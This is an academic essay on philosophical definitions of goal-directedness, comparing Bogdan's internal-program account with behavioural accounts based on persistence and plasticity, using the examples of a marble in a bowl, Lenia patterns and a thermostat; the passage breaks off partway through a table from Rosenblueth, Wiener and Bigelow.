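# Defining goal-directedness in natural systems: explanatory conditions and behavioural conditions

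## Two ways of defining goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is the property of tending towards an end. People ascribe it to a bacterium that swims towards food, an embryo that grows into an adult, a thermostat that keeps a room warm and a charity that tries to eradicate a disease. The study of ends and goals is called teleology, from *telos*, the Greek word for an end, and dates back at least to Plato and Aristotle. Philosophers still disagree about what goal-directedness is. Some define it by something inside the system that produces the behaviour, while others define it by the behaviour alone.

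Swallows leave northern Europe every autumn. The natural explanation, which Okasha (2022) uses as an example in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, is that they fly south to reach warmer climes. This explains what a bird does in September by something that begins some weeks later. But causes come before their effects, so the warmth the bird later reaches cannot cause it to leave. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, thought scientists distrust teleology because they equate it with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization".

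The worry about future causes has a fairly simple answer, which is that the future outcome need not occur. Tugby points out in *Teleology* (2024) that a knife has the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it, in which case no future cutting can have caused anything. Similarly, a swallow that drowns on the way to Africa was still flying there. What made this true was a fact about the bird and its surroundings while it flew, and the two kinds of definition differ over which fact it was.

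### Goals and functions

Goals are easy to confuse with functions. A function is what a part or trait is for, whereas goals belong to processes, behaviour and whole organisms. A stag's antlers have a function, but as Okasha remarks, it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Antlers don't do anything by themselves. Simple artefacts, such as Tugby's example of a coat peg, also have functions but no goals.

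Where something can have both a function and a goal, the two usually coincide. Attracting mates, for example, is both the function and the goal of a bird's courtship dance. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright found an exception in freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that the plankton move to keep the light around them roughly constant, so constant light is the goal. Wright took the function to be maintaining a steady supply of oxygen, which varies with sunlight. Okasha points out that natural selection more likely favoured the movement because it helps the plankton avoid predators, but accepts Wright's point that a behaviour can track one thing and exist because of something else that happens to be correlated with it.

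Nagel and Tugby both hold a theory of functions on which a part performs a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat has the function of gauging temperature because the thermostat has the goal of maintaining a temperature. If this theory is right, we can't explain what a goal is in terms of the functions of the parts, because those functions are themselves explained in terms of goals.

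### An internal program

The philosopher Radu Bogdan defined goal-directedness by a system's internal workings. According to his *Grounds for Cognition* (1994), living things are goal-directed because their genes program them to maintain and replicate themselves by engaging with the world around them. Mineral, plasma or a robot's circuitry could also be goal-directed, provided it runs "means/ends programs that maintain and replicate an internal structure in some environment".

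Bogdan states that running such programs is sufficient for being goal-directed. For this to be a definition, running them must also be necessary, so that nothing else counts as goal-directed. Bogdan calls goal-directedness the key property of life, which suggests that he would accept this stronger reading. Only the stronger reading conflicts with definitions based on behaviour alone.

In this formula, a *program* is a structure inside the system that exists before the process starts and determines how it unfolds and where it ends. In the swallow, it would be whatever inherited arrangement responds to the shortening days, sets a heading and eventually stops the flight. Because the program already exists in September, the explanation doesn't need to appeal to causes in the future. The biologist Ernst Mayr had used programs for the same purpose.

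*Self-maintenance* is activity by which a system preserves the conditions it needs to exist. A swallow maintains itself by feeding, preening and keeping warm, whereas a pebble lasts longer but does nothing in order to last. *Replication* is producing more systems of the same kind. Read strictly, Bogdan's "and" requires a system to do both.

The formula does not include the word *autonomy*, but the word fairly describes what the other elements together require, which is that the program serves to maintain the system that runs it. An airliner's autopilot also runs a program with a destination, but mechanics maintain the aircraft and a factory builds the next one. Autonomy in this sense does not depend on who wrote the program. A manufactured robot that repaired and copied itself under the control of its own programs would meet Bogdan's condition.

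Bogdan's main subject is the mind, and his book opens by asking why organisms take in and process information, and why they have goals. He answers that organisms need information to guide themselves to their goals, and that they have goals because they are material systems with a genetic program for maintaining and replicating themselves. So goal-directedness explains guidance, which means locating and tracking a goal, and guidance explains cognition. To guide itself, an organism must perform certain information tasks. These tasks favour the evolution of suitable cognitive programs, and mechanisms in the body run these programs.

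Bogdan takes this way of explaining from evolutionary biology, and illustrates it with the bad smell of skunks. The proximate explanation is the chemicals they secrete. The ultimate explanation is the smell's function. It is a good defence, and the worst-smelling skunks had the most surviving young. Bogdan wants an ultimate explanation of cognition. On his account, natural selection determines which ways of pursuing goals survive, but organisms pursue goals at all because of the genes.

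If goal-directedness explains why there are minds, defining it by what goes on in a mind would be circular, and Bogdan explicitly rules out circular analyses. A goal in his basic sense is what a program is set up to bring about, or "Goal as Outcome Programmed", as one of his section headings puts it. Desires and plans come much later, in creatures that can model a situation before they act.

### Persistence and plasticity

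The other kind of definition sets conditions on a system's behaviour, not on its internal workings. In a 1945 chapter reissued as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), the Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell noted that an animal usually keeps trying if it has not reached its goal, and that it can reach the same goal from different starting points and in different ways. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 and Nagel in 1961 and 1977 turned observations like these into definitions.

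Behavioural definitions of goal-directedness rest on two properties, *plasticity* and *persistence*. In Nagel's version, as Bedau reports it in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, behaviour shows plasticity with respect to a goal state if the system can reach that state by alternative routes or from different starting points. It shows persistence if the system can, within limits, adjust to internal or external events that threaten to keep it from the goal state. Tugby adds that, for Braithwaite, different starting points could mean entirely different environmental conditions, as well as different positions in the same environment.

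The standard example is the proportion of water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. After a long drink the proportion rises, and both rates change until it falls back; after heavy sweating they change in the opposite direction. The system is persistent because it returns to about 90% after either disturbance, and plastic because it can get there from above or below, through the kidneys, the muscles or both.

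Nagel also gave a more formal version, which Tugby sets out. Let S be the system and G the goal state, and let A, B and C be the parts of S that affect whether it is in G. The list (Aₓ, Bᵧ, C_z) describes the state of S by giving the condition of each part at a given moment. Suppose S is in G at time t₀. A *primary variation* is a change in one item on the list that would take S out of G if the other items stayed the same. S is "directively organised" towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, the parts change in such a way that S is in G, or on its way there, at a later time t₁. Adding a variable for the environment extends the definition to disturbances from outside S.

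In the blood, let A be the rate at which the kidneys remove water and B the rate at which the muscles release it. If A drops while B stays the same, the proportion of water climbs above 90%, so the drop is a primary variation. If B then falls enough, or A recovers, the system has compensated. No system can compensate for everything, and Nagel did not fix how many variations it has to cope with. The wider the range, the more directively organised the system, so goal-directedness of this sort comes in degrees. (Some biologists have since proposed numerical measures.)

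These properties are useful in practice because anyone can test for them without knowing how the system works. For example, a researcher can carry the swallow a few hundred kilometres off its route, release it and watch whether it corrects its course. Such a test can identify a goal before anybody knows what the parts of the system do, which helps if functions depend on goals.

The behavioural conditions count too many systems as goal-directed. Even a marble in a bowl meets them, because it rolls back to the bottom when pushed. They also have trouble with goals that a system never reaches, because persistence and plasticity are patterns in how a system succeeds. Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a dog stuck in a cave, pawing at a door that never opens. Nothing the dog actually does settles that it is trying to get out.

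The obvious repair is to include what the dog *would* have done if the door had opened, which is leave. But suppose it is freezing outside, and the dog would have felt the cold on its nose and decided to stay in. The test then gives the wrong goal. One could add "provided the dog's goal did not change", but that uses the word *goal* to define a goal. Tugby doesn't rule out a better repair. He concludes that patterns of behaviour may well be evidence of goal-directedness, but do not make a system goal-directed.

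### Causes and symptoms

Hard, or explanatory, conditions for goal-directedness concern what explains a system's behaviour, namely an internal program that it uses to maintain and replicate itself. Soft, or symptomatic, conditions concern only observable behaviour, chiefly persistence and plasticity. The two are related roughly as the cause of a disease is to its symptoms. If Bogdan is right, an internal program causes the swallow's persistent flight as the influenza virus causes a fever.

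A symptom can define a complaint, be evidence of it, or measure it. Trouble sleeping defines insomnia, whatever causes it. A fever in January is evidence of influenza, although other infections cause fevers and some people carry the virus without one. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature to follow the course of an infection is using it as a measure. Nagel uses persistence and plasticity to define goal-directedness. Tugby treats them as evidence of it, and a biologist who attaches numbers to them has a measure. Someone can accept the measure and reject the definition, so a successful measurement of persistence does not show that Nagel was right about what goal-directedness is.

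The comparison with disease is too favourable to the explanatory side in one respect. Influenza is caused by a virus, but Okasha doubts that all the systems people call goal-directed have a common cause. Understanding how a tadpole becomes a frog, for example, tells a biologist nothing about how a salamander regrows a limb or how a salmon finds its native stream. If there is no common cause, these systems may share only their behaviour. Okasha also suggests that they may share only an effect on human observers, who are quick to see purpose in things.

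### Nagel's argument from observation

In lectures at Columbia University in 1977, Nagel sorted theories of goal-directedness into three views. On the *intentional view*, the model case is an agent who has an outcome in mind and acts to bring it about. The intention comes before the action, so no cause lies in the future. Nagel objected that many goal-directed things, including simple organisms and parts of organisms, have no intentions. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had tried to extend the view to any inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel could not see how the genetic material that turns a tadpole into a frog resembles a desire or a belief, and Okasha thinks Nagel had a strong case.

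On Mayr's *program view*, a process is goal-directed if an internal program controls it. Bogdan's definition is a version of this view that also requires the programs to maintain and replicate the system. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, identifies three main objections to the program view in Nagel's lecture. First, people do not normally mention programs when they define goal-directed processes. Second, control by a program is not enough, since the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but lacks persistence. Third, Mayr's distinction between programs that experience can modify and programs that it cannot is very hard to apply.

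The knee-jerk is the most interesting of these, but it only works as a counterexample for someone who already thinks that goal-directedness requires persistence, which is the point in dispute. Bogdan could also reply that a reflex on its own maintains and replicates nothing, so we should assess the whole organism.

Nagel defended the *system-property view*, on which a system is goal-directed because of the way its parts are organised. The signs of that organisation are persistence and plasticity, and the view applies equally to people, plants and machines. The soft definition requires only persistence and plasticity. Nagel's full account is not quite purely behavioural, because it also sets a condition on what is inside the system. The variables that govern it must have a certain independence from one another, which excludes things like the marble.

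According to Okasha, Nagel's main argument for starting from behaviour was that people can't see the program that controls an organism, yet they reliably judge which processes are goal-directed and what their goals are. They must be judging by something else, so Nagel concluded that goal-directedness should be defined in terms of behaviour.

Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. How we tell is at best a fallible guide to what goal-directedness is. For example, doctors recognised influenza by its symptoms long before anyone identified the virus, but it was a viral infection all along.

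The reply seems right, but it shows only that a hidden program *could* be what goal-directedness consists in, and Okasha does not claim more. He regards the idea of the genome as a program as a metaphor at best, and would rather look for an inner state that represents the goal. Nagel still has a smaller point. If people do judge reliably from behaviour, then behaviour and the hidden cause must usually occur together, and a defender of programs ought to be able to explain why.

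Nagel himself gave a reason to doubt that these judgements are reliable in 1961, in a passage that Suppes quotes. Physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, but later physicists reclassified them. Nagel thought it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and other systems always has an objective basis.

### What a definition is for

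Some of the disagreement may come from people wanting different things from a definition. Nahas and Sachs (2023), in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, divide recent theories of goal-directed organisms into organisational ones, which start from how a system maintains itself, and behavioural ones, which start from how it deals with its environment. They ask what problem each theory is supposed to solve.

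A biologist might want a notion of goal-directedness to fill gaps that gene-centred evolutionary theory leaves in explaining what organisms do. The biologist needs something to measure in the laboratory or the field, but can accept a blurred boundary because researchers settle borderline cases according to what they are studying. A philosopher who wants to know how minds and purposes fit into nature does not have to supply a laboratory test, but cares a great deal about the boundary and about the difference between goals that arise from a system's own organisation (intrinsic goals) and goals that a maker or user gives it (extrinsic goals). Nahas and Sachs doubt that one account could satisfy both.

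They also warn against reading too much into a useful model. Measurements of persistence and plasticity treat a heat-seeking missile and a bacterium alike, and they may still be good measurements. But this doesn't prove that the difference between the missile's goals and the bacterium's is unreal, just as a Mercator map doesn't prove that Greenland is as big as Africa.

This takes some of the heat out of the dispute, but I doubt it can take out all of it.

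Nagel and Bogdan each define goal-directedness for all systems, so their definitions compete. But a single definition can combine elements of both. For example, Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, ground goals in the self-maintenance of autonomous systems and also require that an action compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy.

The swallow plausibly meets both definitions, but they assign it different goals. On the soft definition, the goal of the flight is whatever the bird corrects its course to reach after a storm or an experimenter moves it, presumably its winter quarters. On Bogdan's definition, the programs behind the flight serve to keep the swallow alive and help it reproduce, and reaching the winter quarters is a means to that. So we need to ask which goal each definition assigns to a system and what each definition misses, as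 well as whether the system meets them.

What a definition misses is the hardest of these to establish, because that requires a standard independent of both definitions. The standard is usually a confident judgement about the case. Bedau begins with two judgements that hardly anyone would dispute: a woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed, and a pendulum coming to rest is not. Such judgements are the best evidence available, but they can be wrong, since people were once just as confident that smoke was goal-directed.

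## A marble in a bowl: where behavioural conditions admit too much

A short calculation shows that a marble in a bowl meets both soft conditions, although hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

Suppose the bowl is full of syrup, so that the marble slides down slowly and does not overshoot. Let x be its distance from the bottom in centimetres, positive on the right and negative on the left. In a shallow bowl the marble's speed is then roughly proportional to its distance from the bottom:

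dx/dt = −kx

If k is 0.5 per second, a marble 4 cm out moves inwards at 2 cm per second and slows down as it gets closer. Its position is x(t) = x₀e^(−kt), where x₀ is the starting point in centimetres. It therefore comes within 1 mm of the bottom after (1/k) ln(|x₀|/0.1) seconds, which is about 7.4 seconds from 4 cm on the right and 9.2 seconds from 10 cm on the left. The marble gets there from either side, so it is plastic.

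If we release the marble at 4 cm again, it is about 3 mm from the bottom after five seconds. If we then flick it out to 6 cm, it turns round and is within 1 mm of the bottom about 8.2 seconds later. The flick only restarts the return, so the marble is persistent too. A harder flick would send it over the rim, but Nagel's definition requires a system to compensate for disturbances only within limits.

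The water in a mammal's blood behaves in much the same way. If x is the difference between the actual proportion of water and 90%, the same equation with a far smaller k could roughly describe what happens after a long drink. Someone who saw only the two graphs could not tell which system had a goal.

Bedau calls both the marble and the blood equilibrium systems, meaning that they settle into a steady state and return to it. A definition can't exclude all equilibrium systems, because the blood is one. Bedau's "equilibrium problem" is to find a condition that admits the blood and excludes the marble.

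### Six repairs

Nagel tried to solve this problem by requiring that a system's variables be independent, which he called *orthogonality*. Within limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. For example, the kidneys could be removing water from the blood at any rate, however fast the muscles are releasing water into it. In the bowl, by contrast, the marble's position fixes the force that pulls it back. The condition is supposed to exclude what Mayr called "teleomatic" processes, which follow from a simple physical law.

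Okasha finds orthogonality somewhat obscure, and Bedau complains that Nagel did not make clear which variables must be independent. So Bedau looks for a counterexample to each possible reading and to some later repairs.

On the simplest reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system, which excludes the marble and the ordinary pendulum. But if a pendulum's bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, temperature joins gravity as a second variable. If the bob hangs from a balloon instead, the pull of gravity varies with altitude, which depends on air pressure. Both pendulums still come to rest at the lowest point, and Bedau thinks it obvious that neither has a goal. Such cases are common, since independent variables such as air resistance affect most real pendulums. A marble in a bowl floating on a choppy pond would also meet the condition.

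Requiring two independent *restoring* forces would exclude the rubber and balloon pendulums, which have only gravity, and admit the blood, which has the kidneys and muscles. It would also admit Bedau's example of a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism independently pull the bob back, yet adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the concentration of water and not to each other.

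Another reading requires the forces that deflect the system to be independent of the forces that restore it. This excludes pendulums, but it also excludes almost everything with a goal, because persistence consists in matching the restoring forces to the deflecting ones. A mammal, for example, would soon die if its kidneys did not adjust to how much it drank.

Nagel therefore made an exception for any dependence that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, whose weighted arms swing outwards when a steam engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. If an engineer unhitches the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the two are connected by the way the machine is put together and not by a law of nature. Bedau replies that if the bowl is shattered, nothing brings the marble back, so the balance of forces in the bowl also depended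 on its structure. This seems to me the best of the counterexamples, because in both the governor and the bowl, general laws supply the forces and a particular arrangement of parts turns them into a correction.

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested a last repair, which is to require that the causal connection between disturbance and restoration not be simple and direct. Bedau answers with a pendulum whose steel bob hangs from a rubber band under a balloon, above an electromagnet. The whole pendulum hangs from the bob of another one, in a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature, which changes the length of the rubber band. The apparatus still has no goal, even though its causal connections are highly indirect.

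The contraption is a less convincing counterexample than the shattered bowl. Traffic on the bridge affects the pendulum, but the position of the bob doesn't affect the traffic, so the traffic is not part of how a deflection leads to its own correction. A defender could require the path from deflection to correction to be indirect, as in negative feedback, where a measured deviation causes a change that reduces it. Bedau says in a note that definitions based on feedback face similar difficulties, but none of the six counterexamples is directed at them.

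Bedau also argues that since adding a magnet or a rubber band makes no difference, adding more complexity of the same kind won't either. But if goal-directedness comes in degrees, as Nagel's formal version allows, many additions that each make no noticeable difference might together make a large one, just as grains of sand can form a heap though no single grain turns them into one. Bedau refers to a more general argument, given elsewhere, against every condition of this type, and the case for giving up the search needs something like it.

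### Behaviour that is good for something

Bedau argues that the marble isn't goal-directed because its return to the bottom benefits nothing. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a steady engine benefits the people who use it. So Bedau proposes that being of value to something is necessary, but not sufficient, for behaviour to be goal-directed. Bedau adds in a note that it is sometimes enough to meet this condition if a suitable person believed or intended the behaviour to be of value.

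A drawback of the qualification is that, as Tugby (2024) argues in *The property of goal-directedness*, grounding a machine's goals in its designer's intentions explains one teleological notion by another.

Bedau tests the proposal by keeping the marble's movement the same and adding someone who benefits from it. In one case, a creature keeps its balance with an organ consisting of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. In another, people put a marble and bowl on various surfaces to find out how stable the surfaces are. In both cases, according to Bedau, the marble now has a function, it is part of a goal-directed system, and its behaviour has a "goal-directed quality". Being part of something larger and more complicated can't explain the change, because a solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

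The test proves less than Bedau needs. The creature already had goals, such as staying upright, and so did the people with the instrument. The marble gains a function within a system that has goals for some other reason. The test leaves open whether value gives that larger system its goals.

Behaviour that goes wrong raises a further difficulty. A trout that repeatedly strikes at an angler's fly is surely after food, although it will get only a hook. The strike does the trout no good, and no person need have thought it would. A natural amendment would require only that such behaviour normally does some good.

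*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) develops a related idea, that goal-directed activity is activity that can go right or wrong. Blood should clot at a wound, but sometimes it clots in an artery and blocks it. The platelets that start the process respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes, rather than to the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a *marker*, and argue that mistakes and mimicry are possible because different things can carry similar markers. An angler's fly, for example, carries markers similar to those of a real insect. The marble responds to the slope it is resting on, not to a sign of anything, and it makes no mistake when it goes over the rim.

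For Bedau, something benefits a plant only if it promotes the plant's own interests, which don't depend on what anyone else wants from the plant. Water meets this condition. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a constant supply of water, but Bedau denies that the water benefits the vortex, because a vortex has no interests. Explaining why plants have interests and vortices don't requires a theory of value, which Bedau doesn't provide.

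The obvious explanation is that a plant maintains and reproduces itself under the control of an internal program, which is Bogdan's condition. Other writers also connect goals with self-maintenance. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats goal-directedness as the tendency of an autonomous organisation to maintain, recover or generate the conditions that keep it viable. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* quotes Mossio and Bich, who say of biological systems that "their goal and their own existence are one and the same thing". Hill and colleagues rely on survival to explain what makes a clot a mistake.

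If interests do come from self-maintenance, the value account brings back part of the hard definition. Bogdan requires the goal-directed system to maintain and replicate itself. Bedau would require this only of whatever benefits, so a steam engine with a governor could have a goal because its users have interests. The value account also doesn't require an internal program to produce the behaviour. And Bedau could avoid the self-maintenance requirement with another theory of interests. Bedau allows, for instance, that people may project value onto nature, in which case they would presumably project goals onto it too.

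### Attractors far from equilibrium

Another way to exclude the marble, from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), is to ask about energy. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen interprets a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor" of a dynamical system. An *attractor* is a region of possible states that the system can enter but not leave on its own. Its *basin* is the set of states from which the system ends up there. The system shows plasticity because different starting points in the same basin lead to the same attractor, and persistence because it recovers from any disturbance that does not push it out of the basin.

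The bottom of the bowl is an attractor too, and its basin extends to the rim, so only the condition "far from equilibrium" can exclude the marble. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, contrast a ball coming to rest at the bottom of a pit with an end state that takes a continuing supply of energy to reach and maintain. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* likewise distinguishes a stable system, which returns to equilibrium without doing any work, from a goal-directed system, which must intervene to hold a state that otherwise wouldn't be an equilibrium. If a mammal's energy supply is cut off, its kidneys stop regulating the water in its blood, whereas the marble needs no energy supply to stay at the bottom of the bowl.

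This improves on counting variables. It excludes the rubber, balloon and magnetic pendulums, all of which can rest at the bottom without a supply of energy. But a small change to Bedau's contraption satisfies it. If a steel marble sits on a flat tray above an electromagnet, it returns to the spot above the magnet after a small nudge, but only for as long as the battery lasts. Maintaining that state takes a continuing supply of energy, yet the marble seems no more goal-directed than it was in the bowl. The bathtub vortex is also far from equilibrium, as are flames and storms.

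Heylighen could reply that the system must do the intervening itself. Busseniers and colleagues compare a leaf that goes wherever the wind blows with a boat that can sail against the wind by zigzagging. They require that the system chooses, "or appears to" choose, its direction. We then need either an account of choosing, which will probably concern the inside of the system, or, if appearing to choose is enough, an account of who it must appear to. Heylighen's own account of where goals come from also concerns the inside of the system. He argues that resilient attractors tend to arise in complex networks of chemical reactions, which produce self-maintaining organisations, and he offers these as a model of the first goal-directed systems.

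### Patterns that restore themselves without energy

Some systems have the opposite problem, since they behave in interesting ways but have no energy to supply. Lenia is a simulated world on a grid whose opposite edges join up. Each cell holds a value between 0 and 1. At every step, a fixed rule raises or lowers each cell's value based on a weighted average of the values around it. With some rules and starting arrangements, compact patterns form and travel across the grid while keeping their shape.

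In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) disturbed four of these patterns by blanking out regions of the grid, so that nearby cells had to compute their averages without those regions. They started each pattern at the centre of ten layouts, facing in each of 360 directions, and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps. Three of the patterns tended to turn away from the blank regions or skirt along their edges. The fourth usually broke down when it met one. The researchers named the avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown, although nobody had designed a mechanism for it.

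To find out how it worked, they blanked out a three-by-three patch of cells at each active point of a pattern in turn. Blanking one flank generally turned the pattern toward the other. Large turns happened only when the pattern became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The points where blanking caused large turns lay next to points where it destroyed the pattern or turned it into something else.

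Cool and colleagues explain this with attractors. The pattern returns to its shape but not necessarily to its heading, because it is exactly as stable travelling north as travelling east. After a severe disturbance it can therefore recover its shape with a new heading. In these patterns the new heading is usually away from the blank region, though the researchers stress that this could have been otherwise.

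If we take their shape as the goal state, the patterns are persistent and plastic. But Lenia has no obvious quantity corresponding to energy, so Heylighen's restriction excludes them. Heylighen motivates the restriction by saying that a ball in a bowl does not show what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness, but Cool and colleagues think the exclusion of Lenia patterns counts against it. They suggest that a measure of goal-directedness might instead use the properties of the attractor and its basin. Living things, Lenia patterns and the ball in the bowl would then all fall on one scale.

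Heylighen could answer that a simulated pattern is only a model of something goal-directed. But no one who defines goal-directedness by behaviour alone can give this answer.

The proposed scale has some basis, because the marble and a Lenia pattern respond differently to disturbance. Like the pattern, the marble has a free variable, since it can come to rest with any side up. But which side is up doesn't affect what the marble does next, whereas a Lenia pattern's heading determines where it goes. This difference is still far from a measure. Cool and colleagues studied four patterns and one type of disturbance, and they leave open whether the geometry of basins is enough.

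### Accepting the marble

The marble would be goal-directed on such a scale, but only slightly. Nagel considered counting equilibrium systems as goal-directed but decided against it, because the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and be superfluous. This objection is good against a yes-or-no definition but weaker against a scale, which can apply to everything and still distinguish between things, as temperature does.

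Bedau's objection from malfunction is harder to answer. Suppose a disease causes a mammal's kidneys and muscles to hold the water in its blood at 85%. These organs may be just as persistent and plastic as before, so on the soft definition 85% is now their goal. Most people would say that the organs are failing to reach 90%. Measuring goal-directedness on a scale doesn't help, because the system would score highly for the wrong goal. A follower of Nagel could accept that 85% is the new goal and say that it is a fault because of its effect on a larger goal, the animal's survival. But that reply doesn't work when the behaviour of the whole animal has gone wrong.

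There is also a practical reason to leave the marble out. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) examines when it is worth ascribing desires to a physical system to predict it. The only desire one could ascribe to a system in equilibrium is "I wish to remain in my current state", which predicts very little. Ascribing a desire to the marble on its way down could also be said to add little, since the equation already gives its position at every moment. But this test makes the boundary depend on what is useful to the person making the prediction.

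### Goals in the eye of the observer

Some would go further and say that a system's goals come from people. In the version Bedau discusses, a persistent and plastic system is goal-directed only relative to a human interest in it. On this view, the marble has no goal because nobody cares where it ends up.

Bedau has three objections to this view. It implies that there could be no goal-directed systems without humans. There are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody. And someone might care very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, but that would not give the marble a goal.

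Okasha's version concerns how things strike us rather than what we care about. In it, goal-directed systems may share only an effect on observers. A firefly's mating display and an immune system's production of T cells, for example, might both simply look to us like the work of something with an aim. If so, goal-directedness is not a *natural kind*, a class whose members share an underlying nature, as samples of gold do. Okasha gives two reasons to doubt that it is one, besides the apparent lack of a common cause. Biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term, although they talk about functions all the time. And psychologists have found that, from an early age, people see purposes where there are none.

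None of these doubts is decisive. Okasha accepts that biologists can describe goals without using the word, and a tendency to see too many purposes does not show that there aren't any. But Bedau's objections don't refute this version either. An undiscovered organism can still count as purposeful because it would strike people that way if they saw it, much as a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red. And caring about a marble is different from seeing it as aiming at something. A more serious difficulty is that people's reactions change, as they did with rising smoke. To say that the earlier reaction was a mistake, Okasha's projectivist needs a standard other than the reaction.

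Observers could also matter in a more modest way. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that whether a physical system shows goal-directed behaviour depends on what we define as the agent. The paper connects goals with a fall in entropy, roughly the narrowing of many possible states to a few. The marble's possible positions narrow in this way as it nears the bottom. But its motion warms the syrup, and if we count the syrup and the bowl as part of the system, the total entropy rises. On this view, once the observer has chosen where the system ends, whether it is goal-directed is a matter of fact.

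Okasha thinks goals could be objective rather than projections if goal-directed processes shared some internal mechanism, most plausibly an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. That would exclude the marble, which represents nothing. Hill and colleagues' markers are another candidate for the shared mechanism, at least among living things. On their account, markers control both clotting and the end of a meal, although the chemistry of the two is quite different. If no common mechanism turns up, Okasha would give up the idea that goal-directed processes form a natural kind. Bogdan's definition would then face the same problem as Nagel's, since both assume that goal-directed systems have something in common apart from their effect on us.

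## A thermostat and a homing torpedo: machines whose goals come from their makers

Goal-directed systems might share a mechanism that engineers call negative feedback, in which a system measures a deviation and reduces it. Thermostats and homing torpedoes work this way, and so does much of the body's chemistry. The marble in the bowl doesn't, so negative feedback could be the condition Nagel was looking for.

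### A heated house

A house loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. It has a 4,000-watt electric heater and a thermostat set to 20 °C. Inside the thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes. When the room drops slightly below 20 °C, the strip closes a switch, which sends a signal along a wire and turns the heater on. As the room warms up, the strip bends back and the heater turns off until the room cools again.

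When it is 0 °C outside, the house loses 2,000 watts at an indoor temperature of 20 °C, so the heater runs 50% of the time. At −10 °C outside, the loss is 3,000 watts and the heater runs 75% of the time. At −20 °C, it runs constantly. Below that, the heater can no longer keep the house at the goal state. At −25 °C, the house settles at 15 °C with the heater always on.

If someone opens a window when it is 0 °C outside, and heat loss rises to 150 watts per degree, the heater starts running 75% of the time and the room stays at about 20 °C, even though the thermostat measures neither the weather nor draughts. So the system is persistent. It is also plastic, because the room can reach 20 °C from 12 °C with the heater on or, in cool weather, from 23 °C with the heater off.

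Now suppose someone cuts the sensor wire while it is 0 °C outside, and a timer keeps the heater running half the time. At first the room stays at the same temperature. If the outside temperature then falls to −10 °C, the room falls to 10 °C. If instead it stays at 0 °C outside and someone opens a window, the room falls to about 13 °C.

The house is still an equilibrium system. If someone closes the window, the room returns to 20 °C, because a cool house loses heat more slowly than a warm one. The gap between the room's temperature and 20 °C shrinks according to the same equation as the marble's distance from the bottom of the bowl. The cut removed only the correction that depended on a measurement, and left the heater, the walls and the electricity supply as they were.

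No such cut is possible for the marble, because the slope under it pushes it back directly, with no separate part that registers its position and signals a source of force. Stopping the return would require flattening or shattering the bowl, which also removes the force. An engineer, by contrast, can unhitch the Watt governor and leave the engine running, and Bedau's example of the shattered bowl does not affect this difference.

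The same difference can be tested by observing behaviour. A candle under the thermostat will keep the heater off while the rest of the room gets cold. No similar error is possible with the marble in the bowl. Tilting the bowl makes the marble settle somewhere else, but the new place really is the lowest point. The steel marble on a tray above an electromagnet met the condition of being far from equilibrium, but it fails this test too, because nothing measures its position.

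The regulation of water in a mammal's blood meets the conditions for goal-directedness. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain releases a hormone, vasopressin, that makes the kidneys retain water. People who can't produce the hormone pass litres of dilute urine a day even when they are short of water. In effect, the disease disconnects the brain from the kidneys, as cutting a wire would disconnect a thermostat from a heater.

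Negative feedback therefore separates the blood from the marble, but it probably also lets in things that hardly anyone would say have goals, such as the size of a fox population. When foxes multiply, they eat so many rabbits that some foxes starve and their number falls again. A defender could reply that nothing *measures* the number of foxes, whereas the metal strip measures the temperature. But if the strip counts as a measuring device because gauging temperature is its function, and functions depend on goals, the definition is circular. The candle test doesn't separate the two cases either, since a disease that kills rabbits will starve foxes even when foxes are few.

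### Purpose defined by feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, is the best-known attempt to define purpose by feedback. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

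They proposed to study any object by its inputs and outputs, leaving out its internal structure. Behaviour, for them, was any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Rosenblueth and colleagues divided it up as follows:

| Kind of behaviour | What marks it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The object does not supply the energy | An object that someone throws |
| Active, purposeless | No final condition towards which it moves | A clock |
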